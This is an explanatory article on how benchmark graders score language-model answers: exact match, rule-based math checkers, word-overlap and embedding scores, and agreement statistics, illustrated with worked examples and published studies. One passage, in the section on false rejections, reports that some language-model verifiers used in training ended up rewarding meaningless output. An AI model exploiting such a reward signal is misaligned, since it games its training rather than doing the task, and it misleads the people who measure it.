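# Exact-match, soft-match and likelihood scoring of language model answers: what each measures and where each misleads

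## What it means to grade an answer against a reference

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, and most benchmarks store a *reference answer* with each question. The tested model writes a *response*, and a grader compares it with the reference and accepts or rejects the response. The share of accepted responses is the model's score. The grader may be a person, a short program or another language model. A benchmark can also score a model without having it write anything, by computing the probability the model assigns to the reference.

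These methods can give the same model very different scores. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, on 301 factual questions. A program that looked for each response in the list of stored answers accepted 12.6% of the responses, while human graders accepted 71.4%.

### The set of correct answers

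*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) defines grading as deciding whether a response belongs to A_Q, the set of all correct answers to a question Q. If the set has only one member, comparing two strings is enough. A mathematical value can be written in infinitely many ways, such as 1/2, 0.5 or 3/6. A program can often show that two of these forms are equal, but there is no such procedure for ordinary language.

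Take the question "Why does ice float on water?", with the reference answer "Ice is less dense than liquid water." Suppose two models respond:

- Response A: "Water expands when it freezes, so the same mass fills more space."
- Response B: "Ice is more dense than liquid water."

Response A is correct but worded differently from the reference, while Response B differs from the reference by only one word and is wrong. A reader who knows what density is can see this, because the same mass in more space means lower density. An automatic grader has to work it out from the reference.

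In general, a grader has only one member of A_Q, or at most a few, and must judge from those whether another text belongs. Many of the missing members are rewordings, like response A, but others are different answers that are also correct. Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of a question asking what Beijing was previously known as, for which the benchmark stores "Peking". "Jicheng" is also right, but it is not a paraphrase of "Peking", so a grader that accepts only paraphrases will reject it.

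Chandak and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only questions that both of their annotators found specific enough to answer without a list of options and that had a unique correct answer. This left 126 of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science. Their findings about graders therefore apply only to questions with one right answer, however it is worded.

Even for rewordings, "means the same" is too loose a test. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) propose that a response can replace the reference if it contains at least the same relevant information and does not add anything misleading or a lot that is superfluous. This relation is asymmetric. If the question is what a Turing machine emulates and the reference is "a computer", the response "a very robust and flexible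 simplification of a computer" leaves nothing out. If the two texts were swapped, the response would leave something out. The relation also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asked which teachers are retiring, but hardly for other questions.

### What each grader takes as input

*Exact match* tests whether the response equals the reference, usually after some fixed clean-up such as lower-casing and removing punctuation. If there are several stored answers, it tests whether the response equals any of them. In effect, it uses the short stored list in place of A_Q. It rejects both responses about ice, so it does not distinguish a correct rewording from a contradiction.

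*Soft match* is any comparison with a reference that gives credit to other wordings. Some versions count shared words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Like exact match, these usually compare only the response and the reference, and ignore the question. Counting shared words works poorly here, because response B shares six of its seven words with the reference and response A shares only one. An *answer matcher* is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the response, and decides whether the response says what the reference says. Because it receives the question, it has the information that Bulian and colleagues' conditions require.

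An answer matcher differs from a *judge without a reference*, a language model that receives only the question and the response. Such a judge has to know or work out the answer itself. The matcher has the reference answer, so it can in principle grade a question it could not solve, and often it only needs to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit. Chandak and colleagues point out that judging without a reference can sometimes be easier. If a task asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the response for a cycle is simple. Comparing the response with one stored graph is harder, and a correct response need not match that graph.

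Using language models to grade answers is somewhat circular. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem": the same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for detecting that two sentences express the same idea are the models being evaluated. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem by limiting the allowed answers, but they test whether a model can pick out an answer rather than produce one.

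*Likelihood scoring* uses the question, the reference and the tested model's own probabilities. It doesn't use responses such as A and B.

### Tokens, sampling and chain of thought

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The probability of a whole reference answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens of the reference in view. Because such products become very small, evaluators add logarithms:

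log P(reference | question) = log p(token 1 | question) + log p(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

For a reference of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.1 and the log-probability is about −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. One pass through the model gives all the terms. However, Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that offer models over the internet do not expose these numbers, so outside evaluators of those models have to grade written responses.

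At each step of writing a response, the model uses probabilities to choose the next token. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable token. *Random sampling* draws a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable ones. With sampling, the same model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a score from a single run depends partly on luck. When the grader is also a language model, its verdicts can vary between runs too. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier tests in which judge models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

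Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer. A grader that scores the response can ignore this reasoning. Chandak and colleagues let the models reason freely, told them to put the final answer between markers, and graded only the text between them. Likelihood scoring has no equally obvious way to handle the reasoning, because the reference contains none.

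### False acceptances and false rejections

A grader makes a *false acceptance* when it grades a wrong response as correct, as a lenient word count does with response B. It makes a *false rejection* when it grades a correct response as wrong, as exact match does with response A. If the stored answers are right, exact match on whole responses makes hardly any false acceptances, so nearly all its errors are false rejections.

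Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write down how the two errors combine in a benchmark score. Let x be the true share of correct responses. Then

measured score = (share of correct responses accepted) · x + (share of wrong responses accepted) · (1 − x).

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 0.54 + 0.04 = 58%. The grader shrinks the true gap of 20 points to 16, a factor of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A model that is right half the time scores exactly 50%, because the correct answers it loses are offset by the wrong answers the grader accepts, so a total score can be accurate even when one grade in ten is wrong.

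The shrinking factor holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rate on every model, and graders often don't. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave 400 trivia questions to nine models, including Meta's Llama-2 13B base model and a version Meta had trained further for conversation. Human graders marked 72.75% of the base model's answers correct and 56.5% of the chat model's. Exact match marked 56% and 0.25% correct. If the error rates were equal, the gap between the two models could only shrink or stay the same. Instead it grew from 16 points to 56, because chat models tend to add extra words around a correct answer, and exact match then marks the whole response wrong.

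### How graders are graded

To find out how good a grader is, researchers have people (or, in mathematics, a trusted program) label a sample of responses, then compare those labels with the grader's. The simplest measure is the percentage of responses on which the two sets of labels agree. Chandak and colleagues give two reasons to distrust it. If the tested models are right 70% of the time, a grader that accepts every response reaches 70% agreement. A grader that can assess only 60% of the responses, and guesses with even odds on the rest, reaches 80%.

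Scott's π corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance term is the two graders' average share of "correct" labels squared, plus their average share of "wrong" labels squared. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and a π of 0 means the graders agree only as often as two unrelated graders with those average shares would.

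The same percent agreement can give very different values of π. Suppose a grader agrees with the humans on 85% of responses. If both label half the responses "correct", chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and π = (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. If both label 90% "correct", chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and π = (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.17.

The low value of π is fair, as the counts show. Of 1,000 responses, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. At 85% agreement, the grader makes 150 errors. Because it also accepts 900 responses in total, 75 of these errors must be false rejections and 75 false acceptances, so it accepts 75 of the 100 wrong responses. A grader that accepted every response would reach 90% agreement, but its π would be slightly below zero.

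Cohen's kappa, which is better known, has the same form as Scott's π but computes chance agreement from each grader's own label shares instead of pooling them. Thakur and colleagues changed from kappa to π because kappa treats a systematic difference between the graders as part of the baseline. Suppose humans accept 50 of 100 responses. One grader makes 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections, while another makes 30 false rejections and no false acceptances. Both agree with the humans on 70 responses, and both get a kappa of 0.40. Scott's π is 0.40 for the first and 0.34 for the second, whose strictness would lower every score.

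Correcting for chance agreement separates graders whose raw percentages look similar. In Thakur and colleagues' trivia test, Llama-3 8B as a grader agreed with humans on well over 80% of responses but had a π of only 0.59. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judge models, which had no reference to work from, with human preferences between pairs of responses. They found that raw agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. That gap is probably somewhat inflated, because the raw figure leaves out pairs that humans called a tie.

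A serious objection to both π and kappa is that they depend on the mix of labels as well as on the grader. A grader that accepts 85% of correct responses and 15% of wrong ones on any test has a π of 0.70 on a sample that is half correct, but 0.44 on a sample that is 90% correct. Both coefficients can take absurd values when samples are small and one label dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports one set of ratings with 78.6% exact agreement and a kappa of −0.11. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately imbalanced validation sets and reports raw agreement with two coefficients that are less sensitive to the imbalance.

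Collot and colleagues recommend dropping chance correction and using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected. It is 0.85 for the grader above on both samples, and it determines the factor by which gaps between models shrink. It seems the better measure for choosing among graders, provided that the labelled sample contains enough wrong responses to estimate the second share. However, most published comparisons of answer matchers use π, and π values from two benchmarks are not directly comparable if the models were right much more often on one than on the other.

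Disagreement among human graders limits how well a scoring method can be checked, and the amount of disagreement varies. Thakur and colleagues had three people compare trivia responses with reference answers. On average, each agreed with the majority vote 98.5% of the time, with a π of 0.96, which is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted toward the majority. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, two annotators saw only a question and an answer, without being told whether it was a reference answer, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, which gives 86.4% agreement and a Fleiss' kappa, an extension of Scott's π to more graders, of 0.73. Most of the disputes concerned questions for which people do not agree on the set of correct answers: ambiguous questions, questions that ask for a list, and questions whose answer changes with time, such as the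 name of the latest series of a television show.

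## Exact match and rule-based checking of short answers

Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a short final answer, such as a number, a fraction or a formula. Models usually write a long derivation before it, so comparing the whole response with the reference would reject almost every response. A rule-based checker therefore finds the final answer in the response, rewrites it in a standard form, and compares it with the reference. It ignores the derivation, so it accepts a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

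### From response to verdict

Checkers find the answer by looking for a marker. Most prompts tell the model to put its answer inside `\boxed{...}`, a LaTeX typesetting command that draws a frame around a formula, or to end with a line that starts with "Answer:". NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers, recommends taking the last marker in the response, because earlier ones may belong to intermediate results. The program also has to count brackets, because a search that stops at the first closing bracket would extract `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{3}}`. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a widely used open-source library, tries a list of patterns instead of requiring one marker. It starts with the most specific pattern, moves towards the most general, and keeps the first match that it can turn into a mathematical object.

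*Normalization* then removes differences that don't matter for the task. For mathematics, these include spaces, dollar signs around a formula, and the choice between `\frac` and `\dfrac`, which print the same fraction at different sizes. Math-Verify goes further and converts 10% to 0.1 and 10 cm to 10. This helps when the model adds a unit that the reference lacks, but a checker that drops units from both the answer and the reference will accept 10 m as a match for 10 cm.

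The comparison usually starts with the two strings. If they differ, the checker tries to read both as numbers and accepts the answer if they are close enough. With a *relative tolerance* t, an answer a matches a reference r if

|a − r| ≤ t · |r|.

The tolerance sets how much rounding is allowed. The response 0.33333 differs from 1/3 by one part in 100,000, so it passes with a tolerance of one in 10,000 but fails with one in a million, which NVIDIA's sample code uses. HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, another toolkit, uses one in a billion by default, with a looser setting for percentages.

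If the numeric comparison is inconclusive, some checkers use a computer algebra library such as SymPy to convert both answers into symbolic expressions, subtract one from the other, and simplify. If the result is zero, the expressions are equal, as with x(x + 1) and x² + x. Simplification can take a very long time on some expressions, so checkers need a time limit. The order of the stages varies between checkers. The one in *Omni-R1* (2026) compares answers first as numbers, then as symbolic expressions, then as text.

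Suppose the reference is 1/3 and the response ends with `\boxed{12/36}`. Extraction gives 12/36, normalization leaves it unchanged, and the string comparison fails. A numeric checker that evaluates both fractions gets 0.333… for each and accepts the answer. NVIDIA's sample code for numeric answers uses a standard Python conversion that cannot parse a fraction bar, so it rejects the answer unless the normalizer has already converted the fraction to a decimal. A symbolic comparison accepts the answer because 12/36 − 1/3 simplifies to 0.

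Accepting 12/36 for 1/3 is wrong when the question is "Write 12/36 in lowest terms". The response has only copied the fraction from the question, but a symbolic checker gives it full credit. Math-Verify guards against a similar case. If the reference is the interval (1, 2), it rejects the inequality 1 < x < 2 by default, because a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise earn credit by repeating it.

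Suppose the response is correct but ends with a full stop. In `\boxed{1/3}.` the full stop is outside the braces, so extraction drops it. In "Answer: 1/3." a search that takes the rest of the line keeps it, and the strings match only if the normalizer strips final punctuation. Otherwise the string comparison and the conversion to a number both fail, and the result depends on whether the symbolic parser accepts the extra character.

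### Xin's audit of four checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures, without human graders, how often checkers fail on such details. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or writing 1/3 as 12/36, so every rejection of these rewrites is a false one. To test for false acceptances, Xin also made rewrites that did change the meaning, such as adding one to a number. Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts on 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 categories.

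Two of the checkers were configurations of Math-Verify, one that looks for LaTeX and one for plain expressions such as 1/2. Another was a string normalizer from the DeepSeek-Math project. The last was a three-stage "cascade" that compares strings, then numbers, then symbolic expressions. Xin scored each checker only on the categories it is meant to handle. The second column of figures adds the other categories back, using Xin's counts.

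| Checker | Accepted, claimed categories | Accepted, all categories | Unreduced fractions such as 12/36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math string normalizer | 95.2% | about 87% | rejects all |
| Three-stage cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | returns no verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | accepts all |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | about 42% | rejects all |

The string normalizer leads the first column partly because it doesn't try to reduce fractions or compare sets, and its failures on those tasks aren't counted there. Across all the rewrites, it does about as well as the cascade. The cascade crashed or ran out of time on 12.7% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, but it was right on every one it could read. A benchmark that treats a missing verdict as "wrong" would falsely reject all the answers on which the cascade crashed or timed out.

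Both Math-Verify configurations accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction with a full stop or a line break after it. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain configuration's. These shares depend on Xin's mix of rewrites, about half of which changed whitespace or punctuation. But the LaTeX configuration also rejected a much larger share of these rewrites (37.2%) than of all the others (about 3%). The difference was much smaller for the plain configuration, at 50% against about 38%.

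The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. A paper that reports only that it used Math-Verify therefore omits which configuration it used, and that can matter a great deal. However, Xin tested each configuration alone, while Hugging Face recommends using both together on model responses, which may well work better than either.

Xin also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers because it uses a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000. If the reference is 5,000, the wrong answer 5,001 is off by one part in 5,000, and the cascade rejects it. If the reference is 10,000, the wrong answer 10,001 is off by exactly one part in 10,000, and the cascade accepts it. In the audit, it accepted none of the off-by-one answers for the 1,081 references below 10,000 and all of them for the 206 references of 10,000 or more. The overall acceptance rate of 16% is therefore the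 share of these larger references in the sample. Tightening the tolerance to one part in a million would only raise the threshold to 1,000,000. Requiring exact equality fixes the problem for questions that ask for a whole number.

The main limit of the audit is that the rewrites are not real model outputs. Models don't add stray line breaks and unreduced fractions at the rates that Xin's program did, so the acceptance rates don't measure a checker's accuracy on a benchmark. Xin does not estimate how much any model's score would change. Also, 2,000 of the 4,990 reference answers are synthetic, because sets and intervals were too rare in the real datasets. Without the synthetic answers, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, which narrows the gap between the best and worst checker from 41 points to 31, and the cascade scores slightly higher than the string normalizer.

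### False rejections on real responses

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on models' responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. They had GPT-4o label whether each of 8,000 responses matched the reference answer. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed with those of human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.93.

More than 99% of the responses that the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86% of the correct responses, a share known as *recall*. Recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four datasets, and below 60% on a set of general science questions. The checkers typically missed equivalences that depend on context. For example, 0.5π matches 90° only if the answer is an angle, and matching 3 hours with 180 minutes requires converting units.

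Recall also fell as the tested models got stronger. The Hugging Face checker's recall averaged 92% on the two models that write long chains of thought and was higher on the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complex and easier for the rules to misjudge. Such unequal error rates can hide progress. If the checker accepts 95% of the correct answers from a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 86% from one that is right 80% of the time, the measured gap is about 12 points instead of 20.

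*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also reports that checkers reject correct answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct and had been rejected mostly because of language, formatting or notation.

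The 38.5% figure is a share of rejected responses, while Huang and colleagues' 14% is a share of correct responses, so the two are not directly comparable. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of correct responses and all wrong ones. If a model is right on 80 of 100 questions, the checker rejects about 11 correct responses and 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model is right on only 40, the checker rejects about 6 correct responses and 60 wrong ones, and the share falls to about 9%. As models improve, a growing share of the answers marked wrong will be correct, even if the checker gets no worse.

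One remedy is to have a language model judge the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues did this during training, some of these language model verifiers improved the trained model, but others ended up rewarding meaningless output.

### How the choice of checker changes a score

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) shows how large these effects can become by comparing three scorers on the same MATH-500 outputs from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with eight responses per problem. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the models had learned in earlier training to put their answers in a box, and often did only that.

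| Scorer | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" line, string comparison | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| "Answer:" line or box, string comparison | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| Math-Verify, symbolic comparison | 96.35% | 94.53% |

For the smaller model, also looking for the boxed answer adds almost 60 points, and switching to Math-Verify adds another 18. In the comparison, the 18-point gain is attributed to symbolic equivalence, such as accepting 2√2 for √8 or 0.5 for 1/2. That probably explains most of the gain, but Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, and the comparison does not fully separate the two effects. On AIME, a competition whose answers are all whole numbers, the same switch adds only 1 to 3 points.

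Which model ranks higher also depends on the scorer. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under the strictest scorer, but the smaller model leads under each of the other two. The strictest scorer mostly measured how often each model followed the instruction about the last line.

Math-Verify accepts x² − 2x + 1 when the reference is (x − 1)², because the two are equal. But if the problem asked for a factored expression, the response is wrong. On such problems, a symbolic checker will accept a response that only repeats the expression it was given to factor.

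Training can change the format of a model's answers, so whether accuracy appears to rise or fall can depend on the scorer. The same comparison includes Qwen3-8B before and after CRISP, a training method that shortens chains of thought. Accuracy rises from 18.55% to 84.97% under the strict scorer and from 78.15% to 85.70% with the box added, but falls from 96.35% to 93.00% under Math-Verify.

Most of the drop under Math-Verify comes from failures to extract the answer. After training, the model often writes only "Answer: X" without a box or LaTeX. Math-Verify's default settings find such an answer only if it is a plain number or arithmetic expression, so they miss answers such as "Evelyn" or "north". Adding a second search for the "Answer:" line raises the trained model's score by 3.2 points and the original model's by at most 0.7. With both searches, the two models score within about a point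 of each other, so the training shortened the responses and left accuracy nearly unchanged.

A fair comparison requires one scorer for both versions, and that scorer must extract answers equally well from both. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that small and compressed models often replied with just "Beignets" when the prompt asked for "Answer: beignets". The study scored the whole reply in such cases, because reading only the answer field would have confused failure to follow the format with failure to answer the question.

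Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, even though their answers are single letters. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports accuracy for ten models on MMMLU, a multilingual multiple-choice test. Accuracy was 52.3% by exact match and 65.8% by a language model judge, and exact match gave the lower score for every model.

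Checking rejected answers by hand or by panel can overturn a ranking. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026), a DeepSeek model scored 7.89 points below a Qwen model on MATH problems under mechanical grading. After a panel reviewed suspected false rejections and restored the answers it unanimously judged correct, the DeepSeek model was 6.89 points ahead, a swing of almost 15 points. This kind of audit looks only for false rejections, so it provides little evidence about false acceptances, but rule-based checkers make few of those.

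Such problems have also affected public rankings. In February 2025, Hugging Face concluded that the mathematics grading on its Open LLM Leaderboard was broken, and it then re-scored all 3,751 submitted models (*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

### Exact match for factual questions

A checker can't use algebra to compare answers to factual questions. The usual clean-up rules for exact match come from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. They put the model's answer and the reference answer in lower case, remove punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduce repeated spaces to one.

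With these rules, "The Eiffel Tower." matches "Eiffel Tower", but "It is the Eiffel Tower" does not. The rules suit names much better than numbers, because removing all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15 and -5 into 5. A SQuAD-style checker would therefore accept 1.5 when the reference is 15. A checker needs different normalization for different types of answer.

To avoid rejecting full sentences, many evaluators accept a response that *contains* the reference. The details of this rule matter:

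- A plain substring search accepts "the Roman Empire" where the reference is "Oman", because the letters appear inside "Roman". *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) treats this version as too permissive and requires the reference to appear as a whole word or phrase.
- A two-way rule also accepts a response that is itself part of the reference, such as "Obama" for "Barack Obama". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) removed this second direction when re-scoring answers to 35,821 factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.31 points for the paper's own training method, 1.24 for a rival method and 1.48 for the untrained model.
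- Some evaluators combine containment with word overlap. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, accept a SQuAD answer if it contains a reference or shares enough words with one.

A containment rule checks only whether the reference appears in the response, not whether the response gives it as the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) gives the example "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper", which a containment rule accepts when the reference is Edward Hopper. A response also passes if it lists ten candidates and any of them is right, or if it adds a false statement to a correct answer. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) separates correct answers with harmless additions from correct answers with false additions, which searching for the reference cannot do. Longer responses create more opportunities for all of these errors.

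Exact match has the opposite problem with longer responses, and it can hide the effects of training. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward came from SanSi, a separate model that passes a question through the same layers several times before choosing among candidate answers. Gan and colleagues varied the number of passes and tested the trained models on 3,000 questions. They scored the answers by exact match and also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare each one with the reference.

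| Reward used in training | Exact match | Graded correct | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.5% | 37.0% | 2.6 |
| SanSi, one pass | 9.6% | 37.5% | 5.5 |
| SanSi, two passes | 19.6% | 46.0% | 4.3 |
| SanSi, four passes | 29.4% | 51.1% | 3.9 |
| SanSi, eight passes | 32.2% | 52.1% | 3.6 |

With the one-pass reward, exact match fell by more than two thirds while the share graded correct hardly changed. The model had started to add words, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference is "Dr. Socrates". With the eight-pass reward, exact match did not improve, although the share graded correct rose by 15 points. A reader who looked only at exact match would wrongly conclude that the one-pass reward ruined the model and the eight-pass reward achieved nothing.

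The grader in this experiment is a language model, so its figures need supporting evidence. Gan and colleagues paired 499 answers with the wrong questions, and the grader marked all of them wrong. When they reworded the instructions, the grader gave 97.4% of 500 answers the same label as before. They also checked whether the longer answers contained several guesses, and found that at most 0.7% of answers offered more than one.

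A containment rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference as whole words, works well on this test because so few answers hedged. The share of answers it accepted was 34.5% before training and about 38.5%, 45.0% and 49.7% with one, two and four passes, always within a few points of the share graded correct. That result depends on the answers being only a few words long, and the same rule would be much riskier for models that write paragraphs.

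### What exact match does well

Exact match rejects many correct answers, but it remains useful because it rarely accepts wrong ones. In the SanSi experiment, all 9,144 answers that exactly matched a reference were also graded correct. An exact match score is therefore close to a lower bound on the true score, provided the reference answers are right and the normalization suits the answer type. Exact match works best when the allowed answers form a closed set, such as option letters or whole numbers, and when the prompt and the extraction rule use the same format.

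Rule-based checking also takes little compute. Xin produced all 307,420 verdicts on five computing nodes without graphics processors. A language model grader would have needed a model call for each verdict, and its answers might have changed between runs. A rule-based checker gives the same verdict every time, as long as the software stays the same. Xin therefore fixed the version of the parsing software that Math-Verify relies on, because its behaviour differs between versions.

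Finally, anyone can read a checker's rules to find out why it made a particular decision. The off-by-one error comes from a single tolerance setting, so a programmer can correct it and re-score every stored response. NVIDIA recommends keeping the extracted answer with each verdict and recording whether extraction succeeded. Evaluators can then tell whether the model gave a wrong answer or the checker failed to find one, which would have immediately exposed the 60-point extraction error in the Qwen3 comparison.

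## Scoring by shared words and by embedding similarity

Exact match gives a response full credit or none, so a response that differs from the reference by one word gets the same zero as a response about something else. Overlap scores give partial credit for the words a response shares with the reference, and embedding scores also give credit for similar words. Two of the best-known overlap scores are BLEU (2002), from machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), from summarization. In both fields, a good output usually stays fairly close to the reference text, whereas a good answer to a question can be worded very differently from the reference.

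### Four scores

*Token F1* treats the response and the reference as unordered collections of words, usually after the same clean-up as exact match. *Precision* is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the response. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · shared words / (words in response + words in reference).

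If a question has several references, the response gets its best score against any of them.

The reference in the ice example, "Ice is less dense than liquid water", has seven words. Response B, which wrongly says "more dense", also has seven words and shares six of them, so its F1 is 12/14 = 0.86. Response A, the correct one about water expanding, has eleven words after the clean-up removes "the". It shares only "water", so its F1 is 2/18 = 0.11.

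*ROUGE-L* takes word order into account. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

ROUGE-L = words in LCS / words in reference.

This is the recall version. Many papers instead report an F-measure, which also divides the LCS by the length of the response and combines the two results as in F1.

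*BLEU* is based on precision. It computes the share of the response's single words, pairs, triples and four-word runs that also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of responses shorter than the reference, because a response consisting of one word from the reference would otherwise have perfect precision.

The table adds two more wrong responses to the ice question.

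| Response | Correct? | F1 | ROUGE-L (recall) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Water expands when it freezes, so the same mass fills more space. | yes | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0 |
| B: Ice is more dense than liquid water. | no | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Liquid water is less dense than ice. | no | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Ice is not less dense than liquid water. | no | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

The only correct response gets the lowest score in every column. Swapping "ice" and "liquid water" reverses the meaning, but F1 ignores word order, so the swapped answer still gets full marks.

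*BERTScore* compares embeddings instead of spellings. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, turns each token in the response and the reference into an embedding that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERTScore matches each response token to the most similar reference token, and the average of these similarities is the precision. Matching each reference token to the response in the same way gives the recall, and the F1 formula combines the two. A response can thus get credit for a synonym. But "more" and "less" occur in the same kinds of sentences, so their embeddings also tend to be similar, and response B's score probably drops very little.

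All four scores give every word about the same weight, but the truth of an answer can depend on one word. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes a version of BERTScore that gives rare words more weight, and reports that it agrees better with human judgements. That should help with names and technical terms. But "not", "more" and "less" are among the most common words in English, so with this weighting the errors in the table would lower the score even less.

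### Negation, numbers, names and length

Adding a "not" lowers F1 less the longer the answer is. If a response copies a 100-word reference and inserts one "not", its F1 is 200/201, or 0.995.

A changed name or number can lower F1 just as little. Bulian and colleagues give the example of a question about two classes of computational problems, with the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP". The response "P is not equal to NP" makes a different claim, but its F1 is above 0.8. F1 can also be too low when the units differ. "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm" are the same range, but they share no words, so the F1 is 0. The clean-up rules can also cause errors. They remove the article "a", so "planet A" becomes "planet", which has an F1 of 0.67 with "planet B".

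F1 falls as a response gets longer, even when the response contains the whole reference. If the reference has r words and the response has n, F1 is 2r/(n + r), which is below 0.5 when the response is more than three times as long as the reference. A correct 20-word sentence that contains a two-word reference name scores 4/22, or about 0.18, far below any wrong response in the table.

### Human grading of short answers, 2022–2024

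To measure how often overlap misleads, Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 human ratings of answers to SQuAD questions, excluding exact matches. The raters judged 55% of these answers equivalent to the reference. Equivalent answers made up a sizeable share at every level of F1 above zero, so an answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3.

Bulian and colleagues then used 9,090 of the rated examples to train BEM (for "BERT matching"), a BERT model that decides whether an answer is equivalent to the reference, given the question. On test data, BEM agreed with the human verdicts 90% of the time. F1 agreed 76% of the time if a score of 0.5 counted as correct, and 83% with a threshold tuned on the training data. BERTScore agreed 71% of the time, even after tuning. This suggests that training a matcher improves agreement by about 7 points over tuned F1, at least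 on answers that resemble its training data.

Human graders scored the twelve systems that Kamalloo and colleagues tested an average of 24 points higher than exact match did. The partial credit given by F1 closed only some of this gap. For InstructGPT without examples in its prompt, the average F1 was 27.5%, while BEM accepted 63.5% of the answers and human graders accepted 71.4%. EMDR², a system that searches Wikipedia before answering, ranked first under both exact match and F1. Under human grading, InstructGPT with 64 example questions in its prompt ranked first, though F1 had ranked it second to last.

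Recognizing paraphrases would have fixed only about half of the 493 cases where exact match rejected a correct answer. In another 21%, the question asked for a list or had many possible answers, and in 15% the answer gave more or less detail than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Most of the rest came from ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. BEM still rejected 217 of the 493 answers. It also accepted 18 long InstructGPT answers that the graders had marked wrong for containing unsupported claims.

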